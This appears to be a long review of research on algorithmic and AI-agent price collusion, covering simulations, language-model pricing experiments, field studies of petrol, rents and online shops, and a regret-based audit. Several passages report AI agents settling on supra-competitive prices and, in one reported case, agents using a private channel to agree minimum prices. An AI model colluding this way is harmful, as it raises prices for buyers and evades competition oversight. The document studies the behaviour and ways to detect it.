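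Timing matters less for agents that remember prices and can see what a rival charges now. Even when these agents changed prices at independent times, their profits stayed very high and they still punished price cuts. When each agent saw only the average price its rival had charged since the agent's own last change, independent timing removed nearly all the punishment. An ordinary shop, which reprices when stock or demand changes, is therefore less exposed to spurious collusion than a repeated auction in which everyone bids at once.

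Agents can also misjudge demand by ignoring their rivals. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales. In one example, a seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells 2.5 − p + 0.4r units on average. With no costs, the competitive price is about 1.56 and the collusive price about 2.08.

Suppose the two prices happen to rise and fall together. When a seller raises its price by 1, it loses 1 unit of sales but regains 0.4 units because its rival's price also rises by 1. A seller that treats itself as a monopolist ignores its rival's price and sees only the net loss of 0.6 units. It fits the demand line 2.5 − 0.6p and calculates that its best price is 2.08, which is the collusive price.

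A seller can learn the true slope of demand if it makes enough random price experiments that are independent of its rival's. A monopolist can shrink its experiments over time and still learn demand almost as well as possible. Wu and Zeevi prove that when competing sellers ignore each other and shrink their experiments in the same way, prices can settle at many different levels. In their simulations, some runs settle near the competitive price and others near the collusive one. If the sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate, prices converge to competitive levels.

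They also prove that a seller earns more by including its rivals' prices in its demand model. When sellers do this, prices become competitive. But the sellers in this model always choose the price that earns most in the current round, so they cannot punish rivals. The result therefore does not show that rivals' prices are a safe input for an agent that plans ahead.

A limit on price levels would catch both kinds of mistake. These agents do not react to rivals' prices, so a limit on reactions would miss both. Banning rivals' prices as an input could even make things worse, because every seller would have to estimate demand as though it were the only one. Rules that require steady experimentation, or that make sellers change prices at different times, would address the cause more directly.

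### Designers who choose the settings

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) looks at the people who configure the agents. In its simulations, two designers each choose a Q-learner's learning rate, discount factor and rate of experimentation. With ten values for each setting, a designer has 1,000 possible configurations. The researchers ran each of the one million pairs of configurations 40 times, with 40,000 rounds per run, in a market where the cheaper seller makes every sale.

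Only one pair of configurations gave neither designer a reason to change. Agents with those settings charged slightly more than the competitive price. The highly collusive pairs all combined two different configurations, and at least one designer in each pair could have earned more by choosing differently. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strong collusion requires somebody to tune both agents together, which they would treat as explicit collusion. They are especially worried about platforms that supply pricing software to competing sellers.

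Their measure of success suits a real business better than Calvano's because it counts the profit lost while the agents are still learning. But they are too quick to infer an agreement from badly matched settings. Few firms can simulate a million pairs of configurations, and a firm seldom knows what its rival is running. Two firms might each install a vendor's default settings without optimising against anybody, and the Las Vegas hotel case shows that a court may infer little from firms buying the same software.

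Limits on inputs would not have separated the competitive pairs from the collusive ones, because every agent had the same input, its rival's last price. To set a limit on reactions, a regulator would have to judge responses that differ between pairs only because of how each agent learned. A price limit would reveal high prices, but to find their cause a regulator would need to know who chose the settings and what they tested them against.

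### Would a firm wait that long?

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel make the best-known criticism of the Q-learning results in *Artificial Collusion*. They examined how the agents work and saw "no immediate reason for alarm". In the journal version, they object that the agents learn collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective, and that the experiments commit competitors to the same algorithm.

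In the middle of Calvano's range of settings, the agents took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That is 97 years for a shop that reprices every hour, or about 19 months for one that reprices every minute. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away counts for less than 1% of the same profit today, so an agent that discounts this way gains almost nothing from a collusive price it reaches hundreds of thousands of rounds later.

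Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that they chose slow learners, and noted that prices start to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its agent in a simulation before using it. But the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes experiments in which collusion broke down once trained agents moved from the training environment to the market. It also finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set actual prices.

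Newer learning methods weaken the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites work by Frick in which a more modern method reached high prices much faster than standard Q-learning. The objection also applies equally to competitive prices, which can be slow to emerge. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran standard learning agents in a market where the cheapest seller takes every sale. Most pairs ended near the competitive price, but agents that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to get there.

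### Language models that reach high prices quickly

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer were the first to report that language models could reach high prices in a few dozen rounds. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), which builds on their experiment, describes how they put GPT-4 agents into Calvano's two-firm market for 300 rounds. Each agent received a plain-English instruction to maximise long-run profit, a table of recent rounds and its own short notes from earlier ones. Nobody mentioned coordination, but the agents soon charged more than the competitive price. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instruction affected how far above that price they went.

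The researchers analysed the agents' notes and identified concern about price wars as one reason for the high prices. That would resemble the deterrence Calvano found, except that the agents started with the idea instead of learning it over hundreds of thousands of rounds. Lee is more cautious about such notes, since a model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its price.

Bichler and colleagues show that the way a firm connects the model to the market can affect whether prices stay high. One version of their agent read the raw history, including the rival's prices, and chose a price every round. Two such agents kept prices high even in a market where the cheapest seller makes every sale. Another version read summaries and, every 25 rounds, set the probabilities that a simple program used to draw prices. Two agents of this kind moved towards the competitive price.

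The two versions differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show that the raw price history alone was responsible. Restricting what only one firm can see is also not enough to bring prices down to cost. When the researchers paired an agent that saw everything with one that could not see its rival's price, the first could set a high price and the second learned to charge a little less, and both prices could stay above cost. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win back sales, then raised it again.

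Differences between sellers can also weaken collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that identical agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one agent was more patient than the other, and to 7% when they had different access to data. Adding more language-model sellers broke up the collusion. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* similarly reports that language-model bidders in repeated auctions colluded in small groups but returned to competing as the number of bidders grew.

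### Four models in one market

Lee tested what happens when sellers use models from different companies. Four firms competed for 200 rounds, each run by the cheapest version of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or DeepSeek's model, with reasoning set to the minimum. Lee tried eleven combinations and ran each 20 times. The agents saw the last 20 rounds of prices along with their own sales and profits, but could not communicate. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. These are some of the results for the last 50 rounds:

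| Firms in the market | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

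The negative figure for GPT reflects overpricing rather than competition. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so far above the monopoly price that many buyers left and profits collapsed. In four Gemini runs, prices stuck at 3.00, with the same result. On average, buyers in both markets did worse than they would have under a monopoly, yet a screen for high profits alone would have passed many of these runs.

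Prices were high from the first round, when every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50 with no history to read. Over the next 30 rounds the agents undercut one another and prices fell. Then Gemini and Claude almost stopped adjusting their prices, whatever level the market had reached. Early on, each responded to about half of new undercuts by lowering its own price in the next round. After round 30, Gemini did so 22% of the time and Claude 18%.

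This is very different from the punishment in Calvano's experiment. If three firms charged 2.05, the fourth could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. Rare retaliation would have made such a cut attractive, but the early price cuts may have taught the agents to expect retaliation. Lee observed only the undercuts the agents chose to make, and did not force a deep cut in a settled market to see what would follow.

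Smaller undercuts did raise the undercutter's profit. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, DeepSeek charged 1.79 on average and Gemini 1.85. This 0.06 gap shifted about a quarter of the possible collusive gain from each Gemini firm to each DeepSeek firm. A regulator looking for the firm that raised the price would therefore find one that profited less than the firms that followed it.

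In Lee's experiments, mixing different models in a market did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Collusion fell most clearly in markets with one of each model. Keppo and colleagues found a stronger effect, but they varied the agents' patience and access to data, whereas Lee gave every agent the same instruction and information. Lee's ranking of the models will soon be out of date, and more capable versions may behave differently.

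A price limit of 1.45 would have caught the average price in every combination of agents except the one with one agent of each model. A limit on reactions would have missed the settled Claude and Gemini markets, where the agents hardly reacted to anything. Restricting inputs might have changed how far prices fell after the opening round, but it could not have changed the opening prices, because the agents chose those with no market history.

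### Agents with a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a similar pricing game with between three and eight agents, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and the goal of maximising its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niches each would cover. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

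This is express collusion between agents, and it leaves messages that an authority could read. A limit on inputs and communication would deal with it by closing the channel. Anthropic reports that agents without a channel still colluded, matching prices to the penny through a public listings board. But identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, and Anthropic gives no price levels for these runs, so it is hard to tell how much buyers lost. Hiding the board would have prevented the matching, but it would also have kept each agent from seeing the price it had to undercut.

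## What do real markets with pricing software show?

Field studies link pricing software to higher margins at German petrol stations and higher rents in American apartment buildings. Researchers have to estimate what those sellers would have charged without the software. A regulator that limited price levels would need a similar estimate for every market it covered.

Higher prices don't always mean collusion. The software may match prices to demand better, charging more in good times and less in bad ones. Or one seller may react so quickly that its rivals give up trying to undercut it. These explanations lead to different predictions:

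| Explanation | A seller with no local rival adopts | One of two rivals adopts | Demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | No change | Little or no change | Prices stay high |
| Better matching to demand | Prices change | The adopter's prices change | Adopters cut prices first |
| One faster seller | No change | Both sellers' prices can rise | No clear prediction |

### Petrol stations in Germany

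German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013, but not whether software made it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden shifts in behaviour between 2016 and 2018. They measured how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival, and counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted most sharply within four weeks of each other. Most of the shifts came in mid-2017, when trade publications say the software became widely available.

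Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can subsidise software and train staff, and its decision should not depend on conditions at one station. In effect, the researchers used prices at stations whose brands had not adopted to estimate what adopters would have charged without the software.

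Adopting pricing software raised the margin between retail and wholesale prices by about 9% on average, but stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, if both adopted, and did not change if only one did. These results are hard to explain by software matching prices to demand better, because that should also help a station without rivals. They also count against the explanation that brands raised their margins everywhere when they introduced the software.

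The estimated effect depends on how the researchers identify adopters. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised a revised analysis that also used stations' responses to crude oil prices and local weather to identify adopters. The share of adopters fell from 30% to 20%, and the average effect on margins rose from 9% to 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all of them adopted, although MSI's (2024) summary of a later talk by Ershov gives 30%. The published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), still found that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

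The timing suggests that the software learned to collude. Margins started to rise about a year after both stations adopted it. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Yet Calvano's simulated agents would need decades to learn to collude if they repriced every hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that such discrepancies may weaken both the field evidence and the experiments. But commercial software trains on past data before it sets any prices, so it may need far less time in the market.

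Petrol is a relatively easy case for a regulator, because wholesale prices give a good idea of how costs change. Even so, the study estimates only how much the software added to margins. The figures for two-station markets imply a margin of about 8.4 cents a litre without software, but that may not be the competitive margin, since Germany introduced price reporting partly because its authorities already suspected tacit collusion. A cap of 8.4 cents at that point would have permitted any existing collusion.

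### Online shops that reprice at different speeds

One fast seller may be able to raise prices without colluding. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large American online retailers. Two retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them early on Sunday mornings. In the three days after one of the Sunday retailers changed a price, the two fast retailers changed their prices for the same product 13% and 34% more often than usual. The fastest retailer was the cheapest. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

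The two-seller market shows why pricing speed can matter. Suppose seller 2 can change its price only once a week, while seller 1 immediately charges its best response. Seller 2 knows that if it cuts its price, seller 1 will cut too, so it has less to gain from a low price and does best by raising its price from 0.55 to 0.57. Seller 1 stays at about 0.50 and earns 0.163 a round instead of 0.160. Seller 2 forgoes only about 0.0004 a round by not charging its best response, compared with 0.009 at the collusive prices, so a limit on forgone profit would probably not detect the price increase.

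Brown and MacKay never observed the five retailers setting prices simultaneously, so they estimated those prices with a model whose demand parameters they fitted to the retailers' actual prices and market shares. Actual prices were 5.2% higher on average than the estimated simultaneous prices, and the difference reduced buyers' surplus by about 4%.

The 5.2% figure depends heavily on the model, which uses Google searches as a proxy for sales and assumes that all five retailers have the same costs. The model also assumes that differences in speed shaped the prices, so it cannot test whether the retailers colluded. It assumes that fast retailers respond before a slower rival has sold much, but in the data they took two or three days. In Brown and MacKay's own theory, a slower response brings prices closer to what they would be if retailers set them simultaneously, so 5.2% may be too high.

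Brown and MacKay's theory also complicates the German result. Margins there did not rise when only one station adopted, which counts against a single fast seller as the explanation. But they point out that two sellers can also keep prices high if both commit to simple rules. Suppose seller 2's program automatically matches about nine-tenths of any change in seller 1's price. If seller 1 cuts its price from 0.60 to 0.52, seller 2's price drops to about 0.59, and seller 1's profit falls from 0.171 to 0.166. The cut is unprofitable even though seller 2's program has no memory and did not have to learn. Market prices alone may not show whether two stations learned to punish price cuts or installed rules like this one.

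More recent evidence from Amazon is similarly ambiguous. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Amazon tended to follow other retailers' price changes in a study by Kim, which used data from November 2024 to June 2025. Kim shows that following can be profitable without communication, and does not claim to prove or disprove collusion. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn’t Always Drive Prices Higher*, the FTC alleges that Amazon's Project Nessie started price rises for others to follow. Amazon rejects the allegation, and the case is ongoing.

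Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, show that in theory a single seller that prices faster than its rivals and commits to its pricing rule for several periods can leave buyers worse off than full collusion would. MacKay told Gelman (2026), in *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more*, that the research had not examined which companies do this, but he named online shops and petrol stations as possible examples.

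### Rents in American apartment buildings

Rental data give researchers a better chance of distinguishing collusion from closer matching of rents to demand, because they cover a deep recession. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) combined rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 with their own record of which management companies used pricing software, built from industry surveys, press releases and social media. By 2019, about a third of the apartments were in buildings that used pricing software, nearly all of it from RealPage.

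The first comparison was between adopters of pricing software and non-adopters, using buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. During the recession, adopters charged lower rents and filled more apartments. Collusion would have kept rents up, so this is good evidence that adopters were matching rents to demand better. During the recovery, adopters charged more and had more vacancies, which could be explained by either collusion or better matching to demand.

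Next they compared neighbourhoods and found that adopters charged higher rents and had more vacancies where more buildings used the same program. Better matching alone would not explain this, because it should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. But cost differences between neighbourhoods might, so the researchers then estimated demand in ten cities.

By one study's estimate, a typical building would lose about 3.3% of its tenants if it raised its rent by 1%. If every building in the study did so, together they would lose only 1.3% of their tenants, because fewer tenants would have somewhere cheaper to go. Landlords who set rents together can therefore charge rents further above cost.

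Calder-Wang and Kim did not have the landlords' costs, so they worked out what costs would make the observed rents the most profitable, first assuming that landlords acted alone and then that all users of the same program acted together. The second assumption implies a bigger markup and so a lower cost. A building's costs should not depend on how closely its rivals resemble it, so they checked which set of costs came closer to meeting that condition. Joint pricing fitted better for both main programs. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs.

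On this estimate, coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019. The test shows only which of two models fits better, not how landlords came to charge the higher rents. The software might set rents to maximise the landlords' joint profit, or it might underestimate how many tenants a landlord would lose by charging more, much as sellers misjudge demand in Wu and Zeevi's simulations.

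Rents set by landlords without pricing software are a poor guide to competitive rents. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that these landlords' markups were about 49% above the most profitable level in the slump of 2009–2011 and 29% below it in the boom of 2016–2019, because the landlords adjusted rents too slowly. A regulator that used those rents as its benchmark would have set its limit too high in the slump and too low in the boom.

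### Why one estimate is $25 and another is $70

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the US president, published a much higher estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It put the cost of coordination at $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. The CEA assumed, without testing it, that landlords using the same program coordinated, and cited Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier work in support.

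The method, which CEA (2024) set out in an appendix, depends on the elasticity of demand, e, the percentage of tenants that landlords lose when they raise rents by 1%. The most profitable rent is:

rent = cost / (1 − 1/e)

The CEA used elasticities from a 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, 4.79 for one building and 1.93 for all buildings together. It assumed that the elasticity for a group of landlords falls in a straight line from the first figure to the second as the group's share of the market grows. If a fifth of a city's apartments use the same program, the elasticity is 4.22. For an apartment there that rents for $1,750, this implies a cost of about $1,335. A landlord with that cost who acted alone would charge $1,687, so coordination adds $63.

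Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised the two elasticities to 3.26 and 1.30, and the same calculation now gives $106. The actual rent has not changed, but the estimated competitive rent has dropped from $1,687 to $1,644. A regulator that had made the earlier estimate a legal limit would now have to decide whether to change it.

Calder-Wang and Kim's own figure is lower because they estimated how tenants move between individual buildings instead of drawing a straight line. In their model, 79% of tenants who leave a building choose one outside the data set, so coordinating landlords win few of them back. Their figure is also for 2019, when rents were lower and fewer buildings used the software.

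In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues think landlords have little to gain from coordinating. They put the best estimate of the effect at about 1.5% of rent. Because 94.3% of American apartments were occupied in February 2026, they argue, rivals have little room to take tenants from a landlord who raises rents. Two of the four have worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases, but the point about capacity is sound and may explain why the effect is small. The four also argue that sharing occupancy data and forecasting demand better should lower rents and fill more apartments. Calder-Wang and Kim, however, found higher rents and lower occupancy in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program.

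Shared information could still change rents without collusion. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test whether it explains the rents observed. They work out which costs could make those rents consistent with competition, whatever the landlords knew about one another. If none of those costs is believable, better information cannot fully explain the rents.

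### Language-model agents in live markets

The data on petrol, allergy medicine and rents end by 2019, before firms could hand their pricing to a language model. Kim's data on Amazon are newer, but nobody can tell from prices alone what kind of software set them. Researchers do not know how many sellers let language models set prices without approval, or whether those agents raise prices in live markets. Such agents settled on high prices in Lee's experiments, but real customers, a wider mix of rivals or a manager who steps in might prevent this in live markets.

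The German method might also fail to find such agents. It looks for abrupt changes in how a station sets prices, especially faster and more frequent repricing. A shop that switched to an agent like those in Lee's settled markets might reprice less often and look as if it had stopped using software. If many sellers relied on the same model, an update could change all their prices on the same day, leaving no unaffected sellers to compare them with. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. With a similar register for language-model agents, including the dates of adoption and updates, researchers would at least not have to guess who uses them.

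## Can competitive behaviour be defined so that data can test it?

Hartline and his colleagues formally define competitive behaviour as limiting forgone profit, and they propose an audit that tests for it using only the seller's own pricing records. Software can meet this definition. But the audit's result depends on which costs the regulator finds believable, and its proven guarantees require more data than almost any market produces.

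### Measuring forgone profit

Calibrated regret compares what a seller earned with what it would have earned under a replacement rule, such as "wherever I charged 0.60, charge 0.52 instead, and leave my other prices alone". Hartline and colleagues define it in their 2024 paper as:

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

The sum runs over all T rounds. In round t, the seller charged pₜ, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold at price p, given its rivals' prices. Its cost per unit is c. The replacement rule is σ, and R is the average gain from the best such rule. A seller is competitive if R approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, so it may make mistakes while it learns, as long as they fade.

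At the collusive prices in the two-seller market, seller 1 earns 0.006 less per round by charging 0.60 than it would by charging its best response of 0.52. This difference is its regret per round, which stays the same however long the market runs, so seller 1 is not competitive.

The formula holds the rivals' prices fixed. Seller 1 may have kept its price at 0.60 because it expected seller 2 to retaliate if it changed, and over many rounds that may have been the profitable choice, but calibrated regret does not account for this. Hartline and colleagues intend this omission because they are concerned about programs that learn how rivals would react to a change of strategy. Such programs can settle on high prices that are not best responses in any single round.

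The definition therefore addresses Judge Breyer's doubts about a remedy, because a firm can follow an order to respond to the prices rivals charge now and disregard what they might charge next. Blum and Mansour showed in 2007 how to convert ordinary learning programs into ones whose calibrated regret approaches zero whatever the rivals do.

### Why one fixed price is too weak a comparison

A simpler measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. Many standard learning programs guarantee that this regret approaches zero over time. But a colluding seller that knows something about its customers can pass a test based on this measure.

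Hartline and colleagues give an example in the two-seller market. Seller 1 can recognise the quarter of buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while seller 2 charges everyone 0.66. By the demand formula, seller 1 earns 0.020 a round from the first group and 0.158 from the second, or 0.178 in total. The best single price would have earned 0.177, so seller 1 has no best-in-hindsight regret.

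Calibrated regret checks the two prices separately. The price of 0.30 is already the seller's best for the low-value buyers, but by replacing 0.66 with 0.52 the seller would earn an extra 0.019 a round, three times the regret in the original example. Under this definition a seller may use what it knows about its customers, but it must use that knowledge to compete.

In 2025, Hartline and colleagues showed that the simpler test can fail even when neither seller has private information. In their example market, seller 2 uses a common type of program that favours the prices with the best total performance so far. Seller 1 can lead this program to charge high prices in a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers then earn more than they would under competition, yet both pass the best-in-hindsight test.

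Hartline's review of learning algorithms explains the weakness with a smaller game. The program judges each option on its whole history. A rival can make one option look good for a long time, then exploit the program while bad results gradually offset the earlier good ones. A program with vanishing calibrated regret keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it used each option. When it switches options, it starts collecting new evidence immediately, so the rival can no longer exploit it this way.

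### What happens if every seller complies

If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, the record of their prices approaches a correlated equilibrium of the stage game. This is a joint pattern of prices in which no seller gains by replacing any price it uses with another. To see why, suppose we pick a past round at random and tell each seller only the price it charged. The most a seller could gain on average by charging a different price is its calibrated regret. If that is zero for every seller, none can gain by switching, so the record is a correlated equilibrium.

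The permitted region is the set of correlated equilibria, which changes with costs and demand. The regulator audits each seller separately, so it never has to calculate the region. The region also allows prices to rise and fall together with demand. In the two-seller market, with prices in steps of 0.05, the most profitable correlated equilibrium is the competitive pair of 0.50 and 0.55. The two sellers therefore cannot both pass an accurate audit and keep charging the collusive prices.

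Hartline rejects the narrower standard of Nash equilibrium because it does not allow for information that sellers happen to share, and because, under standard assumptions about computation, no program can always find such an equilibrium in a reasonable time.

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proposes a looser standard, which is roughly that software should stop using a price if another price always earns more. The paper proves that programs with vanishing calibrated regret meet this standard, provided the differences in profit are not too small. Even this looser standard would exclude the collusive prices in the two-seller market. Seller 1's best price would be only 0.55 even without seller 2, and it earns more at 0.55 than at 0.60 whatever seller 2 charges. But a regulator would still need to know seller 1's cost to make that comparison.

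### How the audit works

In each round, the seller's program records its probability of charging each price, the price it drew, and the quantity sold. It does not have to record rivals' prices or reveal its code. A seller might falsify the probabilities, so Hartline and colleagues suggest that it use cryptography to prove that it drew its prices from the recorded probabilities.

The auditor then estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. Suppose the program charges 0.50 in 2% of rounds, chosen at random. The auditor counts each unit sold at 0.50 as 50 units, counts zero for every round at another price, and averages over all rounds. If buyers would have bought 44% of the time at 0.50, about 0.88% of rounds end in a sale at that price, and multiplying by 50 gives 44%. The estimate is right on average, but it varies widely when the program seldom uses a price.

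Next, the auditor finds, for each price the seller charged, the replacement price that would have earned the most, and adds up the gains to get the seller's regret. It repeats this for every cost in an allowed range and keeps the smallest regret, so that uncertainty about the cost counts in the seller's favour. It then adds a margin of error and passes the seller if the total is no more than twice a target level of regret. With enough data, a seller whose regret is below the target will almost certainly pass, and one whose regret is more than twice the target at every allowed cost will almost certainly fail.

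The 2024 version requires the program to give every price on the list some chance of being chosen in every round. A deterministic program can comply by occasionally picking a price at random. The 2025 version lets sellers leave prices out, but the auditor then assumes that each unused price would have sold as much as possible. That amount is what the seller sold at the next lower price it used, since a higher price cannot sell more. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought.

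Suppose seller 2 charges 0.55 and seller 1 competes honestly at 0.50, trying other prices now and then. Seller 1 can skip prices up to 0.25 and from 0.80 upwards without harming its result. But if it never tries 0.55, the auditor assumes that 0.55 would have sold as much as 0.50 and calculates a regret of about 0.02, more than three times that of the colluding seller. The seller bears the burden of proof, and to meet it has to try the prices closest to its own.

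The audit evaluates the record rather than the program that produced it. Suppose a seller secretly flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or a competitive one, and ends up running the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues would let this seller pass, even if the auditor knew about the coin. They prove that no test based on market data alone can measure what the program might have done instead. An authority would have to examine or run the program to find that out.

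### How much data the audit needs

In Hartline's review, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is of the order of:

(k × p / (a × r))² × log(k / d)

Here k is the number of prices on the list, p is the highest of them, a is the smallest probability with which the program charges any price, r is the target regret, and d is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. Halving either r or a quadruples the data required. The 2024 paper gives the full expression:

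T = 8 × ln(2k² / d) × (k × p / r)² × (1/a + 1)²

The theorem in the main text has a 2 in place of the 8, but the proof in the appendix needs the larger number. To fail seller 1 at its collusive price, where its regret is 0.0062, the regulator needs a target of about 0.003. With a 5% chance of error, the formula gives:

| Prices on the list | Smallest chance of each price | Rounds that guarantee a verdict |
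|---|---|---|
| 19, from 0.05 to 0.95 | 1% | 28 trillion |
| 19, from 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.1% | 2,800 trillion |
| 5, from 0.45 to 0.65 | 4% | 44 billion |

At one price a second, even 44 billion rounds would take about 1,400 years.

Experiments also reduce a seller's profit, and the audit counts that loss as regret. In the first row, the program must pick its price at random in 19% of rounds. When the rival's price is 0.55, a random price earns seller 1 about 0.065 less than its best response, so the experiments add about 0.012 to its regret. That is twice the colluding seller's regret, so an honest seller would fail the audit. With the smaller probability in the second row, the experiments add only 0.001, but the audit needs 100 times as much data.

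These figures come from a guarantee that holds however demand changes. If demand were stable and seller 2 stayed at 0.66, about 18,000 trials of 0.50 would be enough to distinguish a regret of 0.006 from one of 0.003, with a gap of two standard errors. A program that tried 0.50 once in every thousand rounds would need 18 million rounds, and one that tried it 4% of the time would need fewer than half a million. A busy online marketplace could make enough sales to supply that much data, but a landlord or a village petrol station could not.

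The 2025 paper's simulation ran for a million rounds, with random prices in 1% of them. The researchers compared the estimated regret directly with an example threshold, without adding the formal margin of error. At 95% confidence, that margin would have been about 150 in a market where no price exceeds 0.95, so every seller would have failed. A regulator would need a much tighter formula for the margin before using the audit as a legal test. Hartline and colleagues list finding one as an open problem and suggest using the method in online markets with frequent sales.

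Non-collusive software also needs time to learn. Under Hartline's bound for one standard learning program, a seller choosing among 19 prices might need nearly a million rounds before even its best-in-hindsight regret was guaranteed to fall below 0.003. A regulator would have to decide how long a new program may learn before its mistakes count against it.

### The verdict depends on the cost

Even with unlimited data, the auditor cannot read a seller's cost from its prices. The next table shows seller 1's regret at 0.60, with seller 2 at 0.66, under different assumptions about what a unit costs:

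| Assumed cost | Best response | Regret at a price of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true) | 0.52 | 0.0062 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.0029 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.0008 |
| 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.0000 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.0004 |

With a target of 0.003, Seller 1 passes once the regulator accepts that a unit might cost 0.15; the cost does not need to be as high as 0.26. A lower target would be stricter but would require more data.

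This can happen without the seller lying. In the 2025 simulation, two Q-learners knew their true costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. At the true cost, the audit estimated seller 1's regret at 0.012, well above the example threshold of 0.006. At a cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to 0.003, low enough to pass. The 0.012 estimate is also about twice the regret that the demand formula gives for those two prices, so the method can be rough even after a million rounds.

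Hartline and colleagues propose that the regulator investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, much as courts weigh evidence under the rule of reason. They also suggest that vendors of pricing software log the costs that sellers enter. A regulator could then hold a seller to the cost it entered. This works less well if the seller enters an inflated cost, although the log would still give investigators a figure to compare with the seller's accounts.

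The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same. Suppose seller 2 charges 0.55 and seller 1's cost alternates between 0 and 0.2. If seller 1 charges its best response each time, no single cost can explain both of its prices, and the audit finds a regret of at least 0.0025, almost the entire target. A test for procurement auctions lets costs vary from round to round, but it uses every firm's bids and the auction rules, which an ordinary shop's records do not contain.

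### A leader that never reacts

High prices can also arise when only one seller behaves uncompetitively. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers of identical goods that cost nothing to supply. One buyer arrives each round and buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. Competition would bring the price close to zero. The first seller installs a program with vanishing regret. The second then chooses a fixed probability distribution over prices and draws its price from it each round, without reacting to its rival.

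Suppose this second seller, the leader, charges 1 in 37% of rounds. In the others it charges between 0.37 and 1, with probabilities chosen so that, across all rounds, its price exceeds any level q in that range with probability 0.37/q. If the learning program charges q, it makes the sale with probability 0.37/q and so earns 0.37 on average, whatever q is. A slight adjustment to the leader's probabilities makes a price just below 1 the program's best choice, and the program settles there. The leader then makes the sale whenever it charges less, so it also earns about 0.37 a round. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, which matches the level Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report from their numerical work.

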